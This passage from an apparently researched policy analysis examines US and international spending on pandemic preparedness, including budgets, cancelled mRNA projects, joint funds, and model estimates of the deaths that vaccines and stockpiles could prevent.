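The narrowest total is too low because it leaves out research that would help against any new virus. The $6.7 billion is a better starting point, but it includes drugs for threats that don't spread and leaves out the Department of Defense's own countermeasure programs and most of the work of detecting outbreaks and delivering vaccines. Using $7.7 billion instead of $3.1 billion raises any price per life by a factor of 2.5, which is less than the sevenfold range in expected American deaths.

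Funding for state preparedness grants has done worse than funding for countermeasures since COVID-19. CDC's preparedness grants rose from $675 million in 2019 to $735 million in 2025, but after inflation they fell by about 13 percent. Spending on biosurveillance, the systems that detect and track outbreaks, is harder to follow because CDC pays for it under several budget headings. The best available guide is CDC's core budget, which covers most of its public health programs. The Congressional Research Service puts it at $9.2 billion in 2026, compared with about $7.3 billion in 2019, a fall of about 3 percent after inflation. The core budget also covers chronic disease and injury prevention, so a change in the total may have nothing to do with outbreaks.

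### Large requests and a larger need

The Biden administration twice proposed spending much more. In September 2021 White House scientists published a plan to spend $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, treatments, tests and early warning. In March 2022 the president asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years in his 2023 budget. Of this, $40 billion would have gone to ASPR, $28 billion to CDC, $12.1 billion to NIH and $1.6 billion to FDA. The remaining $6.5 billion was for work abroad through the State Department and the US Agency for International Development.

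The request was for mandatory funding, which agencies receive without a new vote every year. That would have protected it from the decline that followed earlier scares. Congress included none of this mandatory funding in the 2023 budget law, though it added about $400 million to the four ASPR lines. The request averaged $17.6 billion a year. Biden asked for $20 billion over five years in each of his next two budgets, and Congress did not approve that either.

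In July 2026 ASPR published a multiyear budget estimating that the country needs $66.9 billion for medical countermeasures from 2025 to 2029. If funding from 2027 to 2029 stayed at the level requested for 2026, agencies would receive $33.5 billion less than that. BARDA accounts for 83 percent of the gap. Its programs, including Project BioShield and pandemic influenza, would need $13.7 billion in 2027, about six times what Congress gave them in 2026.

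Pandemic influenza is the largest single item, at $15.65 billion over the five years. Much of this would pay for better vaccines, drugs that protect people before exposure, and factories that can switch quickly to pandemic production. ASPR lists only $1.42 billion for a group of virus families that includes coronaviruses, which cause about a third of the expected deaths in Madhav and colleagues' simulations. The imbalance is smaller than it looks because about $22 billion of the total is for technologies that could work against many threats, and some of these technologies would help against a new coronavirus.

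ASPR calculated the need without regard to competing priorities, so its estimate is neither a request nor a judgment that every item is worth its price. An agency that doesn't have to choose between purchases will also tend to list more of them. In CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, Prashant Yadav, a specialist in medical supply chains at the Council on Foreign Relations, says the estimate lacks a cohesive plan of action. He thinks the agencies' divided responsibilities make it hard to set priorities if Congress provides only part of the money.

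The estimate also treats the president's request for 2026 as that year's funding, although Congress had already approved more. It lists the stockpile at $750 million, but ASPR's operating plan gives it $1 billion. CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, repeated the $750 million as the stockpile's funding for the current year. The estimate lists BARDA's programs at $1.8 billion, but they received $2.2 billion. Using the enacted sums for both would reduce the gap by about $2 billion, to $31.5 billion.

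Finally, the estimate leaves out emergency supplemental funding. This makes the years comparable, but it means the $33.5 billion "gap" does not predict how much the government will fail to spend. If a pandemic began in 2028, Congress would probably approve far more than that within months, as it did in 2020. That money would arrive too late to build a factory or finish a vaccine trial before the pandemic started.

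### The cancelled mRNA projects

A budget can stay stable while what it buys changes greatly. In 2025 HHS withdrew from mRNA vaccines, the technology behind the most widely used COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for making a piece of the virus. The technology is called a vaccine platform because scientists can quickly adapt it to a new virus by changing those instructions.

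The first large cancellation came in May 2025, when HHS ended an award of about $590 million to Moderna for vaccines against pandemic influenza, including H5N1. The department said the technology was still under-tested and further investment was not scientifically or ethically justified. On August 5 it announced that BARDA would wind down its mRNA vaccine development, affecting 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. HHS ended some contracts, removed the mRNA work from others and turned down proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi. It let a few nearly finished projects continue but said BARDA would start no new ones.

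Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that mRNA vaccines don't protect effectively against infections of the upper airways such as COVID-19 and influenza. He said the money would go to safer and broader platforms that keep working as viruses mutate. Protection against COVID-19 infection did fade within months, but protection against severe illness and death was much stronger and lasted longer. Kennedy's argument is therefore a weak reason to abandon the technology for pandemics, when the first priority is preventing deaths.

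BARDA's appropriation rose from $1,015 million in 2025 to $1,050 million in 2026 despite the cancellations, but they changed the methods the government would rely on. ASPR plans to maintain production of influenza vaccine from eggs, cell cultures and recombinant proteins, which manufacturers already use for licensed vaccines. BARDA still funds other platforms that it hopes to adapt quickly to new threats. The government has given up one of the fastest ways to make vaccine, although its goal is to distribute finished vaccine within 12 weeks of declaring an influenza pandemic.

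### The budget for 2027

The 2027 request would cut ASPR's total budget from $3.69 billion to $3.34 billion, but changes to the budget's layout make some cuts look larger than they are. BARDA's line would fall by $396 million, but about $106 million of that is staff costs that would move to a new management line, so the real cut is about $290 million. The stockpile's apparent cut of $62 million is entirely due to moving staff costs. The layout changes do not explain Project BioShield's cut of $125 million.

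Another budget line, Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense, is misleading in the opposite direction. It would grow from $10 million to $327 million. According to ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*, the money would pay for a reserve of the active ingredients in essential medicines and for making more drugs and medical devices in the United States. That could prevent shortages in a pandemic, but it would also help in a trade dispute or after a factory fire. Counting this line with the four countermeasure lines would shrink the cut from 13 percent to about 3 percent.

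The request would also end the $240 million a year in hospital preparedness grants and cut CDC's core budget from $9.2 billion to $5.5 billion. Part of that cut is again a transfer, because the administration wants to move several CDC programs to other parts of HHS, but it would eliminate others.

Congress rejected a similar request the year before. For 2026 the president asked for $2.83 billion for ASPR, the House proposed $3.51 billion and the Senate $3.62 billion. The final law provided $3.69 billion and kept the hospital grants. Congress has therefore refused both a very large increase and a substantial cut since COVID-19.

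The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 health bill in June 2026. The committee says the bill would add $105 million for medical countermeasures at ASPR. But according to Rock-Torcivia's *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research* (2026), it would cut hospital preparedness by $237 million, leaving ASPR with $44 million less overall. CDC would lose about $1 billion, although its programs for readiness and emerging threats would gain $184 million. The Senate committee did not release its own bill until November 16, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026).

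By early December 2026, Congress had not settled the 2027 budget. None of the 12 annual spending bills was law on November 30, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. A temporary law from September keeps most programs at their 2026 funding levels until December 11, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the White House has suggested another extension to March 31, while some Democrats prefer one that ends in February. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, so under either extension they would write the final 2027 budget, although President Trump could veto it.

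## What other governments and joint funds spent before 2020 and since

Other rich governments spend about the same share of national income on pandemic countermeasures as the United States. The main programs in Germany and Japan each cost close to 0.01 percent of GDP a year, like the four American budget lines, and the European Union's agency costs somewhat less. Most of these programs began after COVID-19, and much of their funding runs out by the end of the decade. The international funds that help poorer countries prepare receive only a small part of what the World Bank and WHO say is necessary.

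Comparing spending before and after COVID-19 is harder outside the United States because few governments report preparedness as a separate item. According to the WHO and World Bank's *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness and Response (PPR) architecture, financing needs, gaps* (2022), national health accounts don't separate preparedness from other health spending, and they omit spending by ministries of agriculture and environment.

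Estimates of the total therefore differ more than tenfold. *Financing the Pandemic Cycle* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2024) puts investment in preparedness at about $10 billion a year. *Closing the Deal* (2025), by the G20 High Level Independent Panel, a group of experts that advises the G20 on pandemic finance, gives $122 per person for high-income countries in 2022, which would be about $150 billion a year for those countries alone. But 2022 was a pandemic year, and the $122 probably includes much that isn't advance preparation. Even the broad US count of $7.7 billion is only about $23 per person. Individual programs are a better guide than these totals.

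### Britain's influenza drugs

Before COVID-19, the British government ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency it faced, ahead of coastal flooding and a major terrorist attack. It stockpiled two antiviral drugs to prepare for one. The UK Parliament's *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works* puts the cost at £560 million from 2006–07 to 2012–13, or £80 million a year, which is about £1.30 per person annually.

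Most of the money went on Tamiflu. The National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013) reports that the government bought nearly 40 million units for £424 million, about £10.60 each. It examined the purchase after members of Parliament worried that regulators had not seen all the trial results and that the government might have bought an ineffective drug. According to BBC News' *Tamiflu drug bill 'shocking waste of taxpayers' money'*, the government wrote off a quarter of the units, including 6.5 million that it threw away because of storage problems, at a cost of £74 million.

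The larger problem in 2020 was that the pandemic was caused by a coronavirus rather than influenza, and Tamiflu does not work against coronaviruses. The UK's public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in its first report, in 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government was still using an influenza strategy from 2011, which the inquiry considered outdated and too inflexible for a different disease. The inquiry also criticized the strategy for putting too little emphasis on preventing the spread of disease. Spending that seems generous for one threat can therefore provide little protection against another.

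Since then Britain has focused more on capacity it could adapt to a new virus. In 2022 it signed a ten-year partnership with Moderna, which has built a factory in Oxfordshire that could make up to 250 million doses of mRNA vaccine a year in a pandemic. The government's 2023 Biological Security Strategy put its spending on biological security at about £1.5 billion a year. This is almost 19 times the yearly cost of the antiviral drugs, mostly because it covers more. The strategy also deals with deliberate attacks, laboratory accidents and antibiotic resistance, so the two figures don't show how much British preparedness spending grew.

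### Standby factories in Germany and the European Union

In 2022 the German government signed five contracts that pay vaccine companies to keep factories ready. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Pandemic Preparedness Contracts Signed for Rapid Availability of Vaccines* (2022) describes them as a way to get vaccines quickly if COVID-19 continued or another pandemic began. The institute is Germany's vaccine regulator, and one of its centers manages the contracts. The newspaper Dawn reported that the economy ministry put the cost at up to €2.861 billion through 2029.

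The companies receive a yearly fee whether or not Germany needs the vaccine. BioNTech agreed to reserve capacity for at least 80 million mRNA doses a year through 2027, almost one for every German, according to FDAnews' *Germany and BioNTech Agree on Pandemic Preparedness Contract*. Wacker and CordenPharma jointly promised capacity for another 80 million doses, which the government can raise to 100 million. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *BioNTech, GSK, CureVac, CordenPharma, Wacker Awarded Pandemic Preparedness Contracts* reports that their standby period runs from 2024 to 2029.

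The maximum cost averages about €360 million a year from 2022 to 2029, or a little over €4 per person annually. If Germany pays most of it during the six years from 2024, the average is closer to €480 million a year. The fees preserve capacity that companies built during COVID-19, so there is no equivalent pre-2020 contract to compare them with.

The European Union created the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) in 2021. The European Commission gave it a budget of €6 billion for 2022 to 2027, or €1 billion a year. In 2023 the Commission signed contracts that reserve capacity for up to 325 million vaccine doses a year for at most €160 million a year, or about 50 cents per dose of capacity. Germany's two contracts with BioNTech and Wacker–CordenPharma provide 160 million doses between them. Germany pays at most €2 to €3 per dose, and less once the other three contracts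 are included.

HERA also finances the European Vaccines Hub, a consortium set up in 2025 to take vaccines from research to production. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *ZEPAI Welcomes HERA Delegation for Exchange on the Future of Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) says the German center is building the hub's network of standby factories and discussing how to combine national and European contracts. Without coordination, a German and a European contract could reserve the same scarce workers and raw materials.

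HERA's budget is small beside the losses it is meant to reduce. In *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022) put the EU's share of expected pandemic losses at about $130 billion a year. They assign the EU 16 percent of the costs and benefits of their proposed global vaccine program, which comes to $9.6 billion of the $60 billion initial investment and $800 million of the $5 billion spent each year afterward. HERA could afford the yearly cost, but its entire six-year budget would not cover the EU's share of the initial investment.

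### Japan's attempt to catch up

Japan had a strong pharmaceutical industry but no COVID-19 vaccine of its own when other countries began vaccinating. Yabuta (2025), in *ワクチン開発・生産体制強化戦略に基づくSCARDAにおける取組み状況について*, compares Moderna's vaccine with an mRNA vaccine from a Japanese company. Moderna began testing its vaccine in people 63 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, while the Japanese company took 437 days. US regulators authorized Moderna's vaccine for emergency use after 343 days, and Japan approved the domestic one after about 1,300. About 40 percent of the Japanese vaccine's extra delay came before its first human trial, so faster trials alone would not have eliminated it.

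The government responded in March 2022 by creating a research agency called SCARDA, which funds vaccines from early research through clinical trials. The Japan Times (2022) reported that it would also give companies and institutions stable long-term support. Yabuta, who was the agency's provost, lists the main sums in the wider vaccine plan:

| Part of the plan | Billions of yen |
|---|---|
| Research on vaccines and new vaccine technologies | 150.4 |
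| University research centers | 51.5 |
| Drug start-ups | 50.0 |
| Factories that can switch to vaccines in an emergency | 327.4 |
| Total | 579.3 |

The total leaves out ¥256.2 billion for large COVID-19 vaccine trials and purchases, and ¥300 billion that the government added to the start-up program when it opened the program to drugs unrelated to infectious disease. The factories make other biological medicines in normal times, so some of their cost would have been worth paying even without a pandemic risk.

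By March 2025 SCARDA was supporting nine vaccine projects and 30 projects on new technologies, including a vaccine grown in rice. The plan has also removed some obstacles at little cost. For example, officials revised the procedure for moving dangerous pathogens within Japan, which had taken more than a month. Yabuta reports that it now takes no more than four days.

These are large one-off sums, not a base budget. The ¥150.4 billion for research, for example, came from a supplementary budget in 2021. The science ministry originally expected to support the university centers for about ten years, according to Science Japan's *A ¥6.5 billion budget granted by the Ministry of Education* (2021). Spread over ten years, the whole plan costs about ¥58 billion a year, or ¥470 per person. Spending the same total over five years would double both figures.

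### How the countries compare

The table compares these programs with the American ones. It uses approximate exchange rates for each period, does not adjust for inflation, and spreads Germany's costs over eight years and Japan's over ten.

| Program | Dollars per person per year | Dollars per $10,000 of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| UK antiviral drugs, 2006–07 to 2012–13 | 2 | 0.5 |
| UK biological security, 2023 | 27 | 5.5 |
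| EU, HERA, 2022–27 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Germany, standby factories, to 2029 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Japan, vaccine plan | 3 | 1.0 |
| US, four countermeasure lines, 2019 | 7 | 1.0 |
| US, four countermeasure lines, 2026 | 9 | 1.0 |
| US, with other HHS countermeasure work and state and hospital grants, 2025 | 23 | 2.5 |

The similar shares of GDP in Germany, Japan and the United States are partly a coincidence. The German figure covers only vaccine capacity, while the American one also covers smallpox vaccine and treatments for radiation sickness. Germans also pay for HERA through the EU budget. Still, no countermeasures-only program in the table costs much more than 0.01 percent of GDP. Britain's broader figure is about twice the broadest American one as a share of GDP, but it covers a different set of risks.

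All of these sums are far below the G20 High Level Independent Panel's recommendation that every country spend at least 0.1 to 0.2 percent of GDP a year. For the United States that would be roughly $30 billion to $60 billion, four to eight times the broad count of $7.7 billion. The recommendation covers response as well as preparedness, so the gap for preparedness alone would be smaller.

Since COVID-19, Germany and Britain have reserved capacity to make mRNA vaccines, and Japan is paying to develop its own, while the US government cancelled much of its mRNA work in 2025. If mRNA vaccines are well suited to the next pandemic, Americans may depend on factories that other governments have kept open.

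### What the joint funds need and receive

Countries also pay into joint funds. The first large one for pandemic vaccines was the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which governments and foundations launched in 2017 with pledges of $460 million. It pays for ways to develop new vaccines faster and for vaccines against diseases such as Lassa fever and Nipah, which companies neglect because they expect few sales. In 2022 donors pledged about $1.5 billion toward CEPI's $3.5 billion plan for the next five years. Those pledges average $300 million a year, or about 4 cents for each person in the world.

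The other main need is for laboratories, trained staff and disease surveillance in poorer countries. The WHO and World Bank estimate that preparedness costs $31.1 billion a year, including $26.4 billion in low- and middle-income countries, or around $4 per person there. The largest item is surveillance and early warning, at $12.2 billion. They calculate that international donors would have to provide an additional $10.5 billion a year. That would cost about $8 per person in high-income countries, slightly less than each American pays for the four budget lines.

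The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, began in 2022 to help meet this need. It opened with $1.4 billion in pledges, according to Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*. The fund's *For a Resilient World* (2026) reports that pledges had reached nearly $3 billion by June 2026. That averages less than $1 billion a year, against a need for $10.5 billion a year.

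Pledges also overstate what has reached the countries. The World Bank's *Pandemic Fund Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025) follows the money to June 30, 2025:

| Stage | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Donors had pledged | 2,672 |
| Donors had paid | 1,732 |
| The fund's board had approved for spending | 925 |
| The fund had passed on | 286 |
| Of which, for projects | 225 |

In its first three years, the fund sent about $80 million a year to projects, less than 1 percent of the estimated need. Over the same period it earned $169 million in interest and other investment income, three-quarters as much as it sent to projects. The board had another $975 million available to allocate. The fund's immediate problem was slow spending, although it would soon have run short of money if it had approved grants as fast as countries wanted them.

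The fund has since moved faster. By March 2026 it had awarded $1.4 billion in grants, and countries had asked for more than six times the money available, according to the Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026). The fund values its portfolio at $11.5 billion, which combines its own $1.4 billion with $4 billion committed by countries and $6.1 billion by international partners. Some of the money from countries and partners would probably have gone to similar work anyway, so the fund's claim that each dollar attracts seven more probably overstates the new spending.

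The first two rounds of grants trained more than 140,000 health workers and improved more than 12,000 clinics, laboratories and other sites. Projects also tracked 31 outbreaks against a target of detecting each one within seven days, reporting it within one more day and completing the first response within another seven. They met the target 52 percent of the time, up from 14 percent in the previous progress report, but rates based on so few outbreaks are unreliable.

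### The American retreat

The United States is the Pandemic Fund's largest donor. In July 2024 the fund announced an American pledge of $667 million, according to Reuters' *Pandemic Fund by World Bank draws over $700 million from US, Germany* (2024). This was two-thirds of the $1 billion that donors had promised toward a new goal of raising $2 billion by June 2025. The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025) warned that the fund's viability would be uncertain if the American money did not arrive.

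By the end of that month the United States had paid $700 million of the $1,117 million it had pledged since the fund began, according to the World Bank. The other $417 million was the only money pledged by any donor without a signed agreement. Losing it would have cut total pledges by 16 percent. That would have seriously damaged the fund but not ended it, since the United States had already provided 40 percent of all the money received.

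The wider US retreat from global health matters more to the poorest countries. President Trump gave notice in January 2025 that the United States would leave WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. His administration also dismantled much of the US foreign aid system in 2025. The United States still promised $4.6 billion for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, according to Devex's *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge*. Some of the clinics and laboratories this money supports can also help detect a new disease.

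Poor countries have little of their own money to replace lost aid. The G20 High Level Independent Panel estimates that low-income countries spent $3.50 per person on pandemic preparedness and response in 2022, and that 78 percent of it came from abroad. Less than 80 cents came from domestic sources. If foreign support fell by half, total spending would drop by almost 40 percent unless those governments nearly tripled their own contribution. Lower-middle-income countries spent less in total, $2.60 per person.

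### Why each country pays too little

A country that prepares for a pandemic also protects its neighbors, who pay nothing for it. Suppose a disease-detection network would cost one country $50 million a year and spare the world $1 billion a year in expected losses. If the country bears 2 percent of those losses, it would gain only $20 million a year, less than the network costs, although the world would be $950 million better off. Several countries could pay for it together, but each would prefer that the others paid.

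Vaccine factories are different because the country that pays can usually claim the first doses. Most of the benefit stays at home, and governments spend accordingly. Germany may pay €2.861 billion for standby capacity but had pledged €169 million to the Pandemic Fund by June 2025, about a seventeenth as much. Japan's vaccine plan is worth more than 30 times its $120 million pledge. Britain promised £25 million, against the £424 million it had once spent on Tamiflu. The next table shows what some of the donors had actually paid by then:

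| Donor | Paid since 2022 | Per person | Cents per $10,000 of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $700 million | $2.10 | 24 |
| Germany | $176 million | $2.10 | 37 |
| Italy | $106 million | $1.80 | 45 |
| Japan | $100 million | $0.80 | 25 |
| China | $50 million | $0.04 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | $12 million | $0.20 | 3 |

These payments cover almost three years, so the yearly amounts are about a third as large. Relative to GDP, the United States gave no more than Japan and less than Germany or Italy. Germany and Italy also contribute through the European Commission, which had paid another $248 million.

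Even vaccine factories help other countries. In the model by Glennerster and colleagues, a country that builds capacity in advance needs to buy less equipment during the pandemic, when it is scarce. This lowers the price for other countries and leaves more for them. The more capacity some countries build, the less the others gain from building their own, so some will be tempted to wait for others to build.

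But in the model, a country can still gain by preparing before others do. If nobody has prepared, demand during the pandemic will be intense, and the first country to build capacity will gain a great deal. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that, after subtracting the program's costs, the United States would gain $61 billion ($183 per person) by acting alone instead of waiting until a pandemic starts, and Brazil would gain $15 billion ($70 per person). If the United States paid a share of the global program based on its population, it would spend about $2.5 billion at the start and $200 million a year. The initial investment would be less than one year's spending on the four budget lines.

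The American gain may be even larger, because the calculation values each American death at $1.3 million, the same as deaths elsewhere, while HHS uses a figure more than ten times higher. The American and Brazilian gains differ mainly because economic losses are greater in a richer country.

Free-riding therefore explains the shortage of money for surveillance in poor countries better than it explains a rich country's failure to build vaccine capacity for itself. Germany's contracts show that a government can decide the domestic benefit is worth paying for. In the United States, the way Congress and the administration set budgets is a more likely obstacle than the hope that another country will pay.

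An international agreement could reduce free-riding by making each large country's participation essential. Glennerster and colleagues point out that a country has more reason to join if the program would collapse without it, because it would then have nothing to free-ride on. Such an agreement could also require rich countries to contribute more, up to the point where they would do better alone. The Pandemic Fund does not make any donor's participation essential. It accepts whatever each donor offers and continues when one withholds its money, which keeps projects running but gives reluctant donors little reason to pay.

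## How many of those deaths preparedness can prevent

Existing preparedness budgets probably prevent about 5 percent of expected pandemic deaths, although anything from 1 to 20 percent is defensible. We can't measure this share directly because we can't rerun a pandemic without the preparations, so most of the evidence comes from models of vaccines. We know less about stockpiles and early warning.

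### Building vaccine factories in advance

After COVID-19 appeared, it took about two years to make enough vaccine for 70 percent of the world's population. Glennerster and colleagues point out that most of the delay came from expanding production, not from discovering or approving vaccines. Their proposed global program would build the factories before a pandemic and aim to vaccinate 70 percent of the world within six months. It would cost $60 billion initially and $5 billion a year.

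They compare the program with a scenario in which governments would still build factories as fast as they could once a pandemic began, and would pay companies to start production before trials had finished. Shortages of equipment and materials would limit this emergency capacity to 4.5 billion vaccine courses a year, at two doses per course.

The program adds capacity for 24 billion courses a year, far more than 5.5 billion people need, because many of the factories will be committed to vaccines that fail. A third of the capacity is for mRNA vaccines and costs $1.50 per course of annual capacity, while the rest costs $3. The average is $2.50, which gives the $60 billion total. About 8 percent of the capacity wears out each year, and replacing it accounts for the $5 billion. Between pandemics, drug companies rent the factories to make ordinary vaccines, and the rent recovers 70 percent of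 the cost.

In the model, there is a 20 percent chance that no vaccine works, a 50 percent chance that both mRNA and older methods work, and a 15 percent chance each that only mRNA or only older methods work. Even when a method works, only 30 percent of its factories will already be making a successful vaccine. Another 40 percent can switch to one, which takes two months for mRNA and six months for older methods. The remaining 30 percent are useless in that pandemic.

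The earliest doses do the most good because they go to the people at greatest risk. Vaccinating 13 percent of the population removes 39.5 percent of the harm that vaccines can prevent, and vaccinating half removes 81.6 percent. Glennerster and colleagues then halve all the benefits to account for people who refuse the vaccine, imperfect protection, and treatments that would have prevented some of the harm anyway. The model has no separate number for refusal, so a reader who expects more of it can only adjust for it by keeping less than 50 percent of the benefits.

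| Present value, billions of dollars | Build in advance | Wait for a pandemic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, after rent | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Benefit before costs | 785 | 246 | 539 |
| Net benefit | 735 | 231 | 504 |

Building in advance completes the vaccination campaign about seven months sooner. The estimate that the United States would gain $61 billion by acting alone comes from the same model, with the program scaled to the American population.

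Glennerster and colleagues value the expected losses from the next serious pandemic at $8.4 trillion, so the extra $539 billion is about 6 percent of those losses. In the model, the program reduces deaths and economic losses by the same proportion, so it would also avert about 6 percent of deaths, or roughly 15,000 of the 240,000 they estimate worldwide each year.

That figure may be too low. The same calculation implies that an emergency vaccine campaign without factories built in advance would avert only 3 percent of losses. COVID-19 vaccines came from such a campaign, and one widely cited estimate is that they prevented almost 20 million deaths, about as many as the pandemic caused. The next virus may be harder to vaccinate against, but a model that gives 3 percent for such a campaign is not optimistic.

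The case for the program holds even under large changes in its assumptions. Changing one assumption at a time within plausible limits never reduced the net gain below $288 billion. Waiting became the better choice only when Glennerster and colleagues cut the probability of a pandemic to a twentieth of their estimate, or cut the share of harm that vaccines can prevent from 50 percent to 3 percent. The 6 percent figure is less secure because it rises and falls with that 50 percent assumption. If vaccines could prevent 30 percent of the harm, the figure would be about 4 percent, and if they could prevent 70 percent, it would be about 9 percent.

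In the model, the first $30 billion of initial spending produces a net gain of $303 billion, and the next $30 billion adds $201 billion. A further $53 billion adds another $201 billion.

Governments have not bought anything on this scale. World production of mRNA vaccine peaked at 580 million doses a month. At that rate, making two doses for 70 percent of humanity would take more than a year and a half. Companies began closing some of those production lines when demand fell.

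### A vaccine within 100 days

Factories can't start making a vaccine until one has been developed. CEPI, the international vaccine coalition, wants to have one ready within 100 days of recognizing a new threat. The first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days, according to CEPI's *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026).

Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated what the faster schedule would have achieved. They fitted a model of the disease to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. They then simulated starting every country's vaccination campaign 232 days earlier, with the first doses arriving on April 20, 2020. The last column below divides their results by the 14.8 million excess deaths that WHO counted for 2020 and 2021. The shares are approximate because the two teams did not count the same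 deaths.

| Scenario | Deaths averted by the end of 2021 | Share of excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine in 100 days, restrictions as in reality | 8.3 million | 56% |
| The same, with ample supply and stronger health systems | 11.0 million | 74% |
| Vaccine in 100 days, restrictions lifted earlier | 5.8 million | 39% |

The third row may be the most realistic, because governments with a vaccine would want to reopen schools and businesses. In that scenario, people live under restrictions for about 70 fewer days per country, but fewer lives are saved than in the first scenario. More than half of the 8.3 million lives saved are in lower-middle-income countries. Only 1.3 million are in high-income countries, which vaccinated sooner in the real pandemic.

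These shares are much higher than 6 percent partly because Barnsley and colleagues assume the vaccine works. If there were a 20 percent chance that no vaccine worked, as Glennerster and colleagues assume, the 56 percent would fall to 45 percent. Most COVID-19 deaths also came after the first few months, which left time for a vaccine to help, and a faster pandemic might not leave that time. CEPI paid for part of the study, which evaluates CEPI's own goal.

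No government has bought this capability yet either. CEPI describes making the 100 Days Mission operational as a task for its next strategy. IPPS (2026), the secretariat that monitors the mission's progress, still lists the need for vaccine investment among its priorities for the year. Fleming, Smith and colleagues mapped grants for coronavirus vaccine research from 2020 through 2025 and found that public funding fell steeply after the early surge, especially in the United States.

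### Vaccines prepared before the virus is known

Another approach is to develop a vaccine against a whole group of viruses. A broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine would work, at least partly, against relatives of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. Health workers could give it to older people while scientists developed a vaccine for the specific virus causing the outbreak.

CEPI's *New study shows all-in-one coronavirus vaccines could save millions of lives* reports that an all-in-one coronavirus vaccine could have prevented up to 65 percent of COVID-19 deaths in the first year. EMJ's *Broadly Protective SARS Vaccine Could Save Lives in Future Pandemics* gives a range of 21 to 77 percent from the same research. It adds that the vaccine alone would be unlikely to contain a virus that spreads as easily as the one that causes COVID-19.

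A model in a 2026 preprint makes it possible to compare these investments. It simulates 2,048 hypothetical pathogens in countries at three income levels and adds up deaths, lost output and lost schooling. The table shows the results for a SARS-like pandemic of a severity expected once in 30 years, relative to a scenario in which developing a vaccine takes 365 days.

| Investment | Cost before a pandemic | Share of losses averted |
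|---|---|---|
| Factory reservations for 0.7 billion more doses a year | $0.4 billion a year | 1–1.5% |
| Factory reservations for 2 billion more doses a year | $1.1 billion a year | 2–2.7% |
| Vaccine in 200 days | $3.5 billion over 5 years | 4.7–5.6% |
| Vaccine in 100 days | $10.5 billion over 15 years | 8.1–9.6% |
| Vaccine in 100 days and 2 billion more doses a year | both of the above | 12–15% |
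| Broadly protective vaccine | about $0.3 billion | 8.7–10% |

The broadly protective vaccine looks very cheap because the $0.3 billion covers only research. The reserve would hold just 100,000 doses. Factories would make the rest after the outbreak began, and buying and delivering them would cost another $17 billion to $21 billion. The vaccine also wouldn't work against influenza. In the model, any given epidemic has about a 22 percent chance of being caused by a sarbecovirus, so cutting sarbecovirus losses by 10 percent would cut losses from all causes by only about 2 percent.

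In the preprint, a vaccine ready in 100 days averts less than 10 percent of losses, compared with 39 to 56 percent of deaths in the COVID-19 study. One reason is that it assumes governments always choose the school and business closures that minimize total losses, which leaves less for a vaccine to prevent. Another is that production is slow. Even with a 100-day vaccine, rich countries need 51 weeks to cover 40 percent of their target population, and the poorest need 111. Reserving 2 billion more doses cuts the wait to 70 weeks in the poorest countries but raises it to 60 weeks in rich ones.

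Some researchers think even the lower estimates overstate the benefits of preparedness. REPPARE, a project at the University of Leeds, argues that the high returns claimed by the G20 High Level Independent Panel, WHO and the World Bank rest on inflated estimates of risk and very optimistic assumptions about effectiveness. The criticism about effectiveness has some merit for vaccines, because all of these models assume that governments and companies carry out the plan competently. None of them accounts for the possibility that a health department cancels its mRNA projects.

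### What stockpiles can prevent

Influenza antivirals have the most evidence of any stockpiled drugs, yet researchers still disagree about whether they save lives. In 2014 the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, published an analysis of the full trial reports for Tamiflu. It found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, but found no reliable evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. The trials could not show whether Tamiflu prevents deaths, because they mostly enrolled healthy people, hardly any of whom died.

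The same year, Stella Muthuri and colleagues pooled records of more than 29,000 patients hospitalized in the 2009 influenza pandemic. The odds of dying were about a fifth lower for patients who received an antiviral than for untreated patients, and about half as high for those treated within two days of falling ill. But doctors chose whom to treat. Patients also had to survive long enough to receive a drug, which makes any drug look more effective than it is. Roche, which sells the antiviral Tamiflu, funded the work.

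If early treatment halves the risk of death, as the favorable result suggests, and one in five of the people who would otherwise die gets the drug in time, the stockpile prevents 10 percent of influenza deaths. Influenza causes almost two-thirds of the expected deaths in Madhav and colleagues' simulations, so this is about 6 percent of the total. The share could be close to zero if Cochrane's doubts are right. The stockpile prevents no deaths in a coronavirus pandemic, as Britain found in 2020.

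Protective equipment works against more viruses, but the United States had little of it. In early 2020 the Strategic National Stockpile held about 12 million usable N95 masks, while officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. The stockpile had sent out 85 million N95s in 2009 and never fully replaced them. It also held roughly 16,600 ventilators. The government ordered close to 190,000 more for about $3 billion, but most arrived after the first wave. Ventilators also require trained staff, and a large share of COVID-19 patients put on one died anyway.

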